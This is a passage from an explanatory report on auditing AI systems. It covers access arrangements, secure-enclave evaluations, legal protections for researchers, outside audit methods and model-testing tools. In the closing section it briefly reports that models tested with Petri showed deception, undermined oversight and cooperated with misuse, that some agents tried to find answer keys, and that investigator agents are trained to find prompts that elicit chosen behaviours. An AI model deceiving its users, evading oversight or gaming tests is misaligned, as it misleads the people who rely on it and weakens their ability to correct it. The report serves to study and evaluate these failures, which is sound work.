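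Some outside auditors prefer to work without inside access to the companies they audit. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for doing so. One journalist told them that inside access "can actually be a trap" because it shows so little, and preferred to analyse outputs, since "the outputs are the real-life impact". An auditor from a civil-society group complained that companies usually give access only to people willing to say nice things about the technology. Companies also tend to ask applicants what they plan to investigate, which gives the company time to prepare. Three-quarters of the tools that Ojewale and colleagues found for controlled access to models and data came from for-profit organisations, so the companies under scrutiny often design the tools that determine what auditors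 can see.

The journalist is right about harms that are already happening. ProPublica did not need Northpointe's formula to show that the risk scores falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and the formula alone would not have shown it. The journalist's argument is much weaker for harms that have not happened yet. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but nobody has asked it to, there are no real-life outputs to collect. Even for present harms, the auditor needs a complete set of outputs. In the benefits agency example, a fourfold difference in error rates was not visible in the files of flagged households alone.

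Much of the danger in inside access comes from letting the company choose what the auditor sees. An auditor who can pick the records, interview staff and compare their answers with the results of outside tests is harder to mislead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors often need more than black-box access but rarely need access to the whole development process, because a test tailored to one system's design will not work on others.

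### The security objection

A company that gives an auditor access to its model risks having the model's parameters stolen. A rival or a hostile government could then use the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator may also be able to work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gives to words, and that a malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a helpful-only version, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator who visits several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

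The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is on-site review, in which the auditor works in a secure room at the company, on the company's machines, and takes nothing away. The International Atomic Energy Agency has over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who examine nuclear facilities in person. Casper and colleagues think similar arrangements could reduce the risk of leaks to about the level a company already accepts from its own employees, who may pose a greater risk because competitors keep trying to hire them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. Both measures protect secrets but weaken the audit, because other people cannot check a conclusion that rests on evidence they are not allowed to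 see.

A company can also keep the model on its own servers and let auditors send instructions to it, so that they could analyse its internals or fine-tune it without being able to copy it. Casper and colleagues warn that designing such a connection is still an open problem, because some seemingly harmless calculations would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters.

Auditors also have information to keep private. If a developer sees the test questions, those questions may end up in the next model's training data, by design or by accident, and the model will score well without being any safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) therefore argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that any workable system must protect the privacy of both sides.

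Two technologies could do this. A secure enclave is a sealed area inside a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside, which outsiders can compare with the fingerprint of the software they expected. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might use one to prove that a published score came from a particular model while keeping the model's parameters secret. Charnock and colleagues judge that both technologies need to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

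### OpenMined's double-blind evaluations

OpenMined, an American nonprofit, has done the most prominent practical work on this problem. Its software, PySyft, lets outsiders analyze data or models they cannot see. In an early project for the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist and violent extremist content online, four outside researchers used it to study recommendation systems at LinkedIn and Dailymotion. According to OpenDP, whose privacy software the project also used, LinkedIn made about 70 million rows of data available for remote queries.

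In 2024, OpenMined then tested secure enclaves with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, at that time called the AI Safety Institute. The trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

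In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such evaluations with real secrets on both sides. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts that no model had ever processed. They came from a safety benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content harmful in Singapore. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure in seven steps:

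1. The developer gathers the model's parameters and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts an enclave in a cloud data centre and pays for it. The host can switch the enclave off but gains no other privilege.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a fake model or fake test for the other to practise with.
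5. Both sides upload their real material. They may black out the parts of their code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed.

OpenMined states that the evaluators never saw the model's parameters and that Google DeepMind never saw the prompts or the responses.

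The pilot fell short of its own design. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that not all of the code could be inspected or checked against the approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is supposed to remove the need to trust the owner of the computer, but here Google owned the computers, supplied the model and helped to vouch for the result. Trask, the lead author, is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. A sceptic would still have to trust Google on some points, though none of this suggests that it cheated.

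The pilot also ran on a single processor, while the largest models need many working together. It protected AVERI's questions, but AVERI had only black-box access: it sent prompts and read answers. The same method could in principle let an auditor run white-box tests on parameters it never sees, which would do more to address the objections of Casper and colleagues.

### Auditors without an invitation

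None of these arrangements helps auditors whom the company doesn't want. They have to use the public product, where the terms of service apply. Longpre and colleagues found that leading AI companies' terms prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws in their models. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. A suspension can end a whole line of research because the auditor loses access to the product. The paper also describes researchers who chose safer topics or shared findings only with friends, based on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues.

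Social media companies set the pattern for limiting what auditors can see. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with Ad Observer, a tool that volunteers used to donate records of the adverts they saw. Facebook implied that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required this, but dropped that explanation after the commission called it inaccurate.

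Auditors in the United States also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, which punishes "unauthorized" access to computers. Christian Sandvig, who had helped propose using simulated accounts to audit platforms, challenged the law in court with other researchers and the ACLU. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) warned that protections written for security testing may not cover someone who tests a model for bias or harmful advice.

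A company can still bring a civil case. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) after the nonprofit published research on hate speech on the platform, accusing it of breaking the terms of service by scraping data. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. Even a successful defence takes up a small nonprofit's money and time. The journalist Ojewale and colleagues interviewed described the amount of legal work needed to launch a single tool as "insane".

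Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer two protections, called safe harbours, to researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (the legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research (the technical one). To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, or they could review suspensions through a transparent appeal, which leaves the final decision with the company.

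Adoption has been slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, launched a voluntary standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

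OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its network of outside testers and decides what work to offer them, which for some is five to ten hours a year. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to agree on the timing with the company first. That is normal practice in computer security, where early publication helps attackers. It makes less sense when a researcher finds that a chatbot gives worse advice to one group of people, since publication puts nobody at risk and delay mainly helps the company.

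Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, and only if people can still claim compensation for harm. Safe harbours protect auditors who use the access they already have, but do not oblige companies to show them anything more.

### A legal right to data, and the reaction to it

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to data. Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public on its service, and those at nonprofit bodies can qualify. Researchers who want internal data must apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish the results free of charge. The research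 must concern risks to society in the EU or the measures a company takes against them. If the regulator approves, the company must hand over the data or propose an alternative that protects its security or trade secrets.

The route to internal data opened only in October 2025. Unlike any AI company's access programme, it lets a regulator decide which researchers get access. But it does not cover developers whose products fall outside the law's definitions of a very large platform or search engine, however capable their models are. The journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues was "very skeptical" of the whole approach and would have preferred an exemption from the American hacking law. In the journalist's experience, platforms required to provide access have always found ways to make it useless for real accountability. That complaint gained some support in December 2025, when the European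 Commission, which has separate investigative powers, fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Later that month the US State Department imposed visa restrictions on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor Americans' views. One was Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others led nonprofits: Imran Ahmed of CCDH, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Ahmed, a US permanent resident, went to court, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

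The American government presented the measure as a defence of free speech, and some of these groups do campaign for platforms to remove content as well as study what platforms show. An auditor who only measures and publishes might therefore feel less exposed, but many nonprofits, including CCDH, do both research and campaigning, and a visa ban applies to the person whichever activity provoked it. Even when European law forces a platform to release its data to a researcher, another government can still refuse that researcher entry.

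## Tools for auditing deployed systems from outside

An auditor can collect evidence without the company's help in four main ways. The auditor can use a program to copy what the system displays (scraping), pose as different users (a sock-puppet audit), ask real users for records of what the system showed them (data donation), or use the law to obtain a public body's files (a records request). Auditors often combine these methods because each misses evidence that another can provide.

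### Scraping

Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, define scraping as sending a platform repeated queries under different conditions and collecting the results. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ride-hailing service charges more in poor districts. The auditor picks pairs of addresses equally far from the same destination, one in a poor district and one in a rich one. A script enters each trip on the service's web page and saves the price with the time and address. It requests both prices in a pair within about a minute, since demand changes quickly, and repeats the round every half hour for several weeks. The auditor then compares the prices within each pair.

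Many auditors run such scripts with Selenium, a free tool that automatically clicks and types in a web browser. Its developers made it for testing websites, but Ojewale and colleagues found its code among the most popular in their survey of audit tools.

A scraper can collect misleading data when the service sends it a different page from the one a customer would get. For example, the service may set prices using a customer's past trips, and the script has no past trips. The script may also break when the company redesigns its page. If it finds nothing where the price used to be, a careless auditor could record that no car was available. A journalist told Ojewale and colleagues that scrapers "break all the time with all these edge cases" and take a huge amount of work to maintain.

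Some platforms offer an official data connection, or API, which is more stable than a scraper as long as the platform doesn't change the terms. Another interviewee complained that Reddit and Twitter had begun charging for API access, and that Twitter's prices were "astronomical". The interviewee blamed the charges on AI developers who were copying both sites to train models.

### Sock-puppet audits

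With fake accounts, an auditor can test whether a system treats people differently because of who they appear to be. Suppose the question is whether a video platform recommends more self-harm videos to teenagers than to adults. The auditor might proceed like this:

1. Create 40 accounts, half with a stated age of 14 and half with a stated age of 30, and keep the location, device and time of use the same.
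2. Have a script play the same 20 videos on every account, in the same order.
3. Record the next 200 recommendations that each account receives.
4. Ask reviewers to label the videos without telling them which account received which.
5. Compare the two age groups, and also compare accounts of the same age with one another.

The last comparison matters because platforms vary their recommendations at random and run experiments on users. If two accounts set up as 30-year-olds differ from each other as much as the teenage accounts differ from the adult ones, the auditor has no evidence that age caused the difference.

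The auditor assigns each account's age, so a clear gap between the groups is good evidence that the stated age caused it, but poor evidence of what happens to actual teenagers, who don't watch 20 videos in a fixed order without pausing. The platform may also detect the script and treat the account differently. A government auditor interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues warned that simulated inputs "might not be realistic combinations of features". Galdon-Clavell and colleagues suggest that members of the affected community help design the accounts. This makes the invented users more realistic, but the auditor still doesn't know how many real users see the harmful videos.

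### Data donation

Auditors can answer that question only with records from real users. The auditor recruits participants, explains what the software will collect, and asks them to install a browser extension or send in a file exported from their account. The auditor then removes personal details and analyses the combined records. Donated records can include other people's posts and messages, which makes names harder to remove.

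The Markup, an American nonprofit newsroom, paid a panel of Facebook users to install Citizen Browser, an application that captured what Facebook showed them. In January 2021, The Markup reported that Facebook was still recommending political groups to panel members, although the company had promised to stop before the 2020 US election. Facebook blamed technical problems when a senator asked for an explanation. A scraper could not have collected this evidence because the recommendations appeared only inside people's own accounts.

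Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project relied on volunteers who installed an extension called RegretsReporter and pressed a button when they regretted watching a video. In 2021 Mozilla reported that 71% of the videos they flagged came from YouTube's recommendations. This figure doesn't measure what share of YouTube's recommendations people regret. Only 1,662 of the 37,380 people who installed the extension flagged anything, and people who install such a tool probably care more about the problem than most viewers do.

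A year later Mozilla used the extension to run a randomized experiment with 22,722 participants. Each got a button for rejecting videos, which sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. The most effective kind, "Don't recommend channel", prevented only 43% of unwanted recommendations. The volunteers were still unusual people, but random assignment made the comparison between groups fair.

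*FairFare* (2026) describes a more recent project that used donated data in a pay dispute. Researchers worked with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado to build a tool that estimates the "take rate", the percentage of the passenger's payment that the platform keeps. If a passenger pays $20 and the driver receives $12, the take rate is 40%. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed records of more than 76,000 trips. Union organisers said in interviews that the tool had helped influence their state-level advocacy.

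The number of trips makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 45 drivers contributed about 1,700 trips each on average, and trips by the same driver tend to be similar because people keep to particular hours and areas. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trips per driver and ρ measures how alike one driver's trips are, from 0 (no more alike than trips by different drivers) to 1 (identical). If ρ were only 0.05, the 76,000 trips would provide about as much information as 890 independent ones. That is still enough for a useful average, provided the drivers are typical, but drivers who cooperate with a union may work longer hours than others or may have joined because their pay was poor.

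### Records requests

Freedom-of-information laws require many public bodies to release documents to anyone who asks. An auditor first finds out which office uses the system and what records it keeps, then might request the contract, the user manual, the vendor's own tests and a table with one row for each decision. If the agency refuses or blacks out passages, the auditor can narrow the request or appeal. MuckRock, an American nonprofit, helps people file and track these requests.

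To audit risk scores, ProPublica used the scores that the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, released for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 who had been scored before trial, then searched the county's court records by name and date of birth to see who had faced new charges. In a random sample of 400 cases that it checked, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

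That check missed a second mistake. For people scored late in the period, ProPublica had less than two years of later records. It kept those who had reoffended and left out those who had not. The economist Matias Barenstein later calculated that this had raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from about 36% to 45%. The mistake made little difference to the comparison of error rates between Black and white defendants, so the main finding still held. Barenstein could discover the mistake only because ProPublica had published its data.

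Official records also reflect the habits of the officials who keep them. Court files record charges rather than crimes, so if police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, Black defendants will appear more likely to reoffend than they are, and some of what an auditor counts as errors will not be errors. The files also take time to understand. The same government auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are" and what their columns mean. The biggest gap is that these laws rarely apply to private companies. Even when a public agency holds the documents, a vendor may claim that they contain the vendor's trade secrets.

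### Eticas Foundation's community-led audits

Eticas Foundation works with the people a system affects to choose among these methods. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues argue that outside auditors usually test only the problems that occur to them, while people who deal with a system every day know its quirks. They also object to contests that leave volunteers to find faults on their own, because a person who has been harmed may not know how to turn the experience into a case.

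A community-led audit has a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, the auditors and the community choose a system, study how people experience it, and list everyone involved and who has power over whom. They then check what data they can lawfully obtain, bring in allied organisations and design the study. During execution, they collect the data, analyse it and write recommendations. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend a third phase of action, such as a lawsuit or a campaign for a new law, because audits tend to achieve more with one. They advise partners to fit the audit's scope to the planned action, since a court and a newspaper may need different evidence.

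Listing the people involved can change the audit method. The user of a program that screens job applications is a personnel officer, but the people at risk are the applicants, who never see its output. Data donated by users would therefore come from the wrong group. The partners might instead interview applicants, or recruit some of them to submit applications that differ in one planned respect. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues call these recruits "experimental users", real people whose actions the auditor sets. The partners could also run a "comparative output" audit, which compares a system's predictions with what later happened or with another system's results.

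The foundation's 2026 guide applies the approach to six past investigations from four countries, carried out over nearly a decade, according to Eticas Foundation's *Latest News*. One concerns RisCanvi, a tool that has rated prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia since 2009. Prison authorities consult it on matters such as parole and have applied it to 7,713 prisoners. Eticas Foundation calls its investigation the first adversarial audit of an AI criminal justice system in Europe, where "adversarial" means that the auditors worked without the operator's cooperation.

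The auditors interviewed prisoners and people who worked with RisCanvi, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with the factors it uses. They concluded that prisoners knew little about the tool, that many staff did not trust it and had not been trained in how it weighs its factors, and that it might be neither fair nor reliable. The interviews are good evidence for the first two conclusions, and the first matters even if the scores are accurate, because prisoners cannot challenge a score they do not know exists.

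Reliability is much harder to judge from outside. To calculate error rates as ProPublica did, an auditor needs each prisoner's score and a record of what that person did after release. Even those records would be incomplete, because a prisoner kept in prison because of a high score has no chance to prove the prediction wrong. The audit therefore gives the Catalan authorities good reason to release the individual scores for testing, but it does not establish how often RisCanvi is wrong.

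The guide's ride-hailing case involves possible discrimination by place. The service was unavailable 27% of the time in Roma neighbourhoods. That is a problem for a resident who needs to reach a hospital, whatever the cause, but an auditor needs a comparison to judge whether it points to discrimination. If the service were unavailable 25% of the time in similar neighbourhoods without a large Roma population, the difference could easily be chance. If it were unavailable 5% of the time there, the company would need to explain the gap. The remedy also depends on the cause. An algorithm might send too few cars, drivers might refuse the trips, or few drivers might live nearby, and an auditor who sees only "no cars available" cannot tell which.

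Eticas has also examined whether Uber, Cabify and Bolt complied with competition, labour and consumer protection law in Spain, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *A recently launched algorithmic audit finds compliance problems with ride-hailing platforms* (2025). Testing against existing law avoids a common weakness of outside audits, because the auditors did not have to invent their own standard and an authority or court can enforce each law.

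Community partners can have a stake in an audit's findings. Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* lists a taxi project with Sergi Cutillas and Tito Álvarez, a leader of Barcelona's taxi drivers. Taxi drivers know the trade better than any outside auditor and have suffered from the arrival of ride-hailing apps, but they compete with those apps and would gain from a damaging report. An auditor can manage this conflict of interest by settling on the method before seeing any results and publishing the data so the companies can check the work.

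### What 435 audit tools are for

Eticas builds much of its method around talking to people and planning what to do with the results, but most audit tools help with neither, according to a survey by Ojewale and colleagues. The survey grew out of a Mozilla Foundation project on open-source audit tools. Besides conducting interviews, they collected 435 tools that existed by 2023 and sorted them into seven stages of an audit.

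| Stage | What the tools help auditors do | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems worth auditing and the harm they may cause | 43 | 10% |
| Standards identification and management | Decide which principles and rules to apply | 194 | 45% |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through access the operator controls | 13 | 3% |
| Data collection | Gather evidence independently | 43 | 10% |
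| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what a system does | 126 | 29% |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider public | 2 | 0.5% |
| Advocacy | Organise a response to the harm | 14 | 3% |

Standards and performance analysis account for 320 of the 435 tools, about 74%. Harms discovery, audit communication and advocacy together account for 59. Both audit communication tools make charts of datasets, and the survey found no public registry of audit reports.

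The count includes more than software because Ojewale and colleagues define "tool" broadly. The largest category consists mostly of documents such as statements of principle and checklists, and only 8% of its tools included any code or data. The count also omits software that companies and auditors keep to themselves, since the survey covered publicly listed tools. A small number of tools does not always mean there is a shortage. One well-run registry of audit reports might be enough for the whole field, and an advocate may achieve more with phone calls than with a new application.

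The interviews are better evidence of a shortage, because practitioners were dissatisfied even with the stages that have many tools. They found the standards too vague, or focused on fairness at the expense of privacy and safety. One auditor from a civil-society group was nervous that lawmakers had put the word "audit" into policies without answering "What are we auditing for?" An employee of a large technology company wanted regulators to separate what the law requires, what a competent company should do, and what the best companies could do beyond that.

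Practitioners also doubted some of the most popular measuring tools. The best-known example on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, a method that gives each input a share of the credit for a model's prediction. If SHAP attributes a loan rejection mostly to the applicant's postcode, the applicant may conclude that moving house would help, although the calculation does not establish that. Official guidance often recommends SHAP, but Ojewale and colleagues cite research that such scores are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is fair.

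The survey found no tools for several important jobs. One was cleaning and organising data, which took more manual work than any other stage and which auditors wanted help with. Many auditors wrote their own software, sometimes because nothing available could handle the size of the system. One auditor inside a company did so for a different reason. If the auditor's team controlled the testing tools, colleagues could not easily take the question to someone else.

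Home-made software is hard to maintain. One interviewee suggested giving tools expiry dates so that nobody would rely on an outdated one, and others asked for maintenance funding. Grants for new tools have been modest. Mozilla Foundation's *Auditing AI* announced support for eight open-source projects in 2023, with up to $50,000 for each. That may pay for a first version, but it will not pay for someone to repair a scraper every time a platform changes its pages.

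### Tools since 2023

Later work has begun to fill the gap in harms discovery. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system that guides ordinary users in looking for harmful patterns in AI-generated images, discussing them with others and reporting them. In a three-week study, 45 people used it to audit Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. Discussion helps users learn whether others independently got the same stereotype, which would make it less likely to be an accident and worth measuring.

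Two studies asked future users what such tools should do. In *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (2026), people without AI expertise took part in design workshops based on two health-related prediction systems. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Ryan and colleagues worked with educators in Hawaii, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching. A local teacher would notice a chatbot misrepresenting a Hawaiian tradition, which a standard test would probably not detect. Workshops can establish what people want from a tool, but not whether it would help them find more faults.

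Eticas produced a practical guide for the same audience through the DIVERSIFAIR project. According to Women in AI's *Empowering Communities to Audit AI* (2025), the guide gives steps for assessing a system without insider access, and combines scraping and bot tests with interviews.

Many evaluation tools exist, but they still leave gaps. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a follow-up to the survey, criticises them for often working in only one language and ignoring the setting in which people use a system. Tests in six languages found large differences in how well language models performed. An auditor who tests a benefits chatbot only in English could therefore approve a service that gives poor answers to many of the people who depend on it.

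Developers also keep adding to the two largest categories. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gained a bias-measuring program for beginners in November 2026. The user uploads a table, chooses a sensitive attribute such as sex, and receives the "demographic parity difference", the gap between two groups' approval rates. If an employer accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 15 percentage points. A standards tool added in October links each obligation in the EU's AI Act to the evidence an auditor would expect to see, which is useful for anyone with access to a company's documents.

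In the benefits agency example, the bias program could not compare the two groups until the agency released its records of the households the model had not flagged. Auditors gain little from new methods of analysis when they lack the data to analyse.

### Why the missing stages matter

The benefits example also shows what the scarce kinds of tool could contribute. Each family knows that its own payment stopped, but it may not know that a model was involved or that other single parents lost theirs too. A service that collected complaints could reveal the pattern before anyone tested the model. After the test, someone has to explain to a legislator that error rates of 8.5% and 2.1% mean the agency wrongly suspended payments to about one in 12 single-parent households and one in 47 other households. The families then need someone to help them recover their money.

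A few projects already do this kind of work, such as the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which connects advocates who fight cuts to public benefits made with algorithms. In an earlier survey of audit practitioners by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, more than 65% said they had an unmet need for audited organisations to commit to fixing problems within a set time. One person interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues argued that, for people who design audits, "it should be as important to design the consequences and penalties".

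Software cannot impose penalties. Some interviewees said that audited organisations had blocked the publication of results or restricted what the audit could cover, and a better way of presenting findings would not have helped them. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, goes further, arguing that audits place the main burden of accountability on the people with the fewest resources, and that adding social questions to a technical audit does not change this. On that view, more tools for affected communities could make matters worse by giving unpaid people more of the work of proving that a company's product is harmful.

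The objection is reasonable for projects that end with a report. The Colorado drivers spent 18 months collecting figures that the platforms already had. A law requiring the platforms to disclose their take rates would have spared them the effort and covered every driver instead of 45. But legislators seldom pass such a law without evidence that it is needed, and the organisers believed that their figures had helped them make the case. *FairFare* acknowledges that turning numbers into policy is complicated.

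Besides software, Ojewale and colleagues call for legal protection for auditors, help for those whom companies sue, and rules requiring organisations to disclose the AI systems they use. They describe the goal as "infrastructure" instead of a collection of tools. Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, draws the same distinction for ethics work in software companies, arguing that giving one employee a tool does not change the wider process around that employee.

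Records requests are the clearest example of auditors combining software with legal power. MuckRock makes it easier to write to a government agency and to notice when a reply is late, but the agency replies because the law requires it to. A private company can usually ignore the same kind of request.

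## Tools for testing general-purpose models

An auditor can test a hiring program on job applications because the program has a known purpose. People use the same general-purpose model to write software, plan holidays and ask about medicines, and no auditor can test everything they might ask. Auditors instead test the model on a sample of tasks and use the results to draw conclusions about risk. The third premise, valid measurement, depends on whether the results support those conclusions.

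### The parts of a model test

Evaluators commonly run their tests on a framework, a software package that gives tasks to a model and records what it does. METR built its own in 2023 but has since switched to Inspect, which METR (2026) calls widely adopted. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit. A test in UK AISI's *Inspect* has three parts:

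- The dataset contains the tasks, usually with a correct answer or grading guidance for each.
- The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. It may send the model one question, or let the model work as an agent that reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats.
- The scorer marks the answer, either by matching text or by asking a model to grade it.

One example in the documentation is a hacking exercise in which the model must find a piece of text, called the flag, hidden on a sealed-off Linux computer. The model can run commands and write programs, and it has three attempts and 30 messages. It passes if the flag appears in its answer.

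Each of these settings can change the result. A model that fails when limited to 30 messages might succeed with 300. To avoid mistaking faults in the set-up for failures of the model, METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks and adjusts the surrounding software, then runs the real test on separate tasks. When Inspect uses a model to grade answers, the default grader is the model under test, so an auditor has to remember to choose a different one.

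No framework determines how much risk a test result implies. Suppose a model finds 40 flags out of 50. The auditor still has to judge whether real networks resemble the exercise, whether a criminal could have done as well without the model, and whether the company's safeguards would have blocked the attempt. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the skill, had poor tools or declined to try.

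### Who builds and maintains the tools

| Tool | Purpose | First built by | Now maintained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Running tests | UK AISI | UK AISI and Meridian Labs |
| Petri | Probing behaviour in simulated conversations | Anthropic | Meridian Labs |
| Docent | Searching records of agents' work | Transluce | Transluce |
| Investigator agents | Finding prompts that cause a chosen behaviour | Transluce | Transluce |
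| Time horizons | Measuring how difficult a task a model can complete | METR | METR |
| AILuminate | Comparing how models respond to hazardous prompts | MLCommons | MLCommons |

Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made tests, which saves a small nonprofit a lot of programming. Inspect also makes many evaluators dependent on one government institute. The team that maintains the test library wrote on Manifund, a charitable funding site, that it expected £53,000 from the institute for three months' work.

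Petri automates the conversation as well as the scoring. A researcher describes a situation to explore, such as an assistant that discovers fraud by its employer. An "auditor" model then plays the user over many turns and simulates any tools the tested model tries to use. A "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says this lets a researcher test an idea with only minutes of hands-on effort. In the first trial, Anthropic tested 14 leading models on 111 such situations and found cases of deception, undermining of oversight and cooperation with misuse.

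Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and later handed it to Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI company. A developer no longer decides what goes into future versions, but Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An outsider who runs the standard scenarios on a new Claude will therefore largely repeat Anthropic's own check, and needs to write new scenarios to learn much more.

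A single test can produce a thousand transcripts of agents at work, far more than a small team can read closely. Transluce's Docent, which UK AISI lists among the add-ons for Inspect, summarises, groups and searches transcripts. An auditor could use it to search for every run in which the agent tried to find the answer key. The model that does the searching can miss things, so the auditor should also read a random sample by hand.

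Transluce trains language models called investigator agents to find prompts that make another model behave in a chosen way. The agent writes a prompt, a scorer rates how close the reply comes to the target behaviour, and training makes the agent more likely to write successful prompts. This can uncover a rare failure that ordinary testing would miss, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will run into it.

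MLCommons, whose members include AI developers, built the AILuminate benchmark to make models comparable. It has prompts in 12 hazard categories, and some of the prompts are secret so that developers cannot train on them. Grading models flag replies that break the rules, and the tested system receives one of five grades. In the first version, released in 2024, a system could get the top grade only if fewer than 0.1% of its replies broke the rules.

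### How METR measures time horizons

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates.
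2. It runs the model six times on each task.
3. Software and staff look for runs in which the model cheated, and reviewers correct the scores.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the method, found that the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a person about two hours.

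The figure measures the difficulty of a task, and a model may finish a ten-hour task in much less time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people who set the times were new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors complained that many people overstate its precision.

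Two reanalyses support that complaint. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

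Time horizons are therefore better evidence of a trend than of whether one model has crossed a threshold. If a rule required extra safeguards above 20 hours, a model measured at 20 hours might have a true time horizon anywhere from about nine to 46 hours.

### What 1,000 clean trials establish

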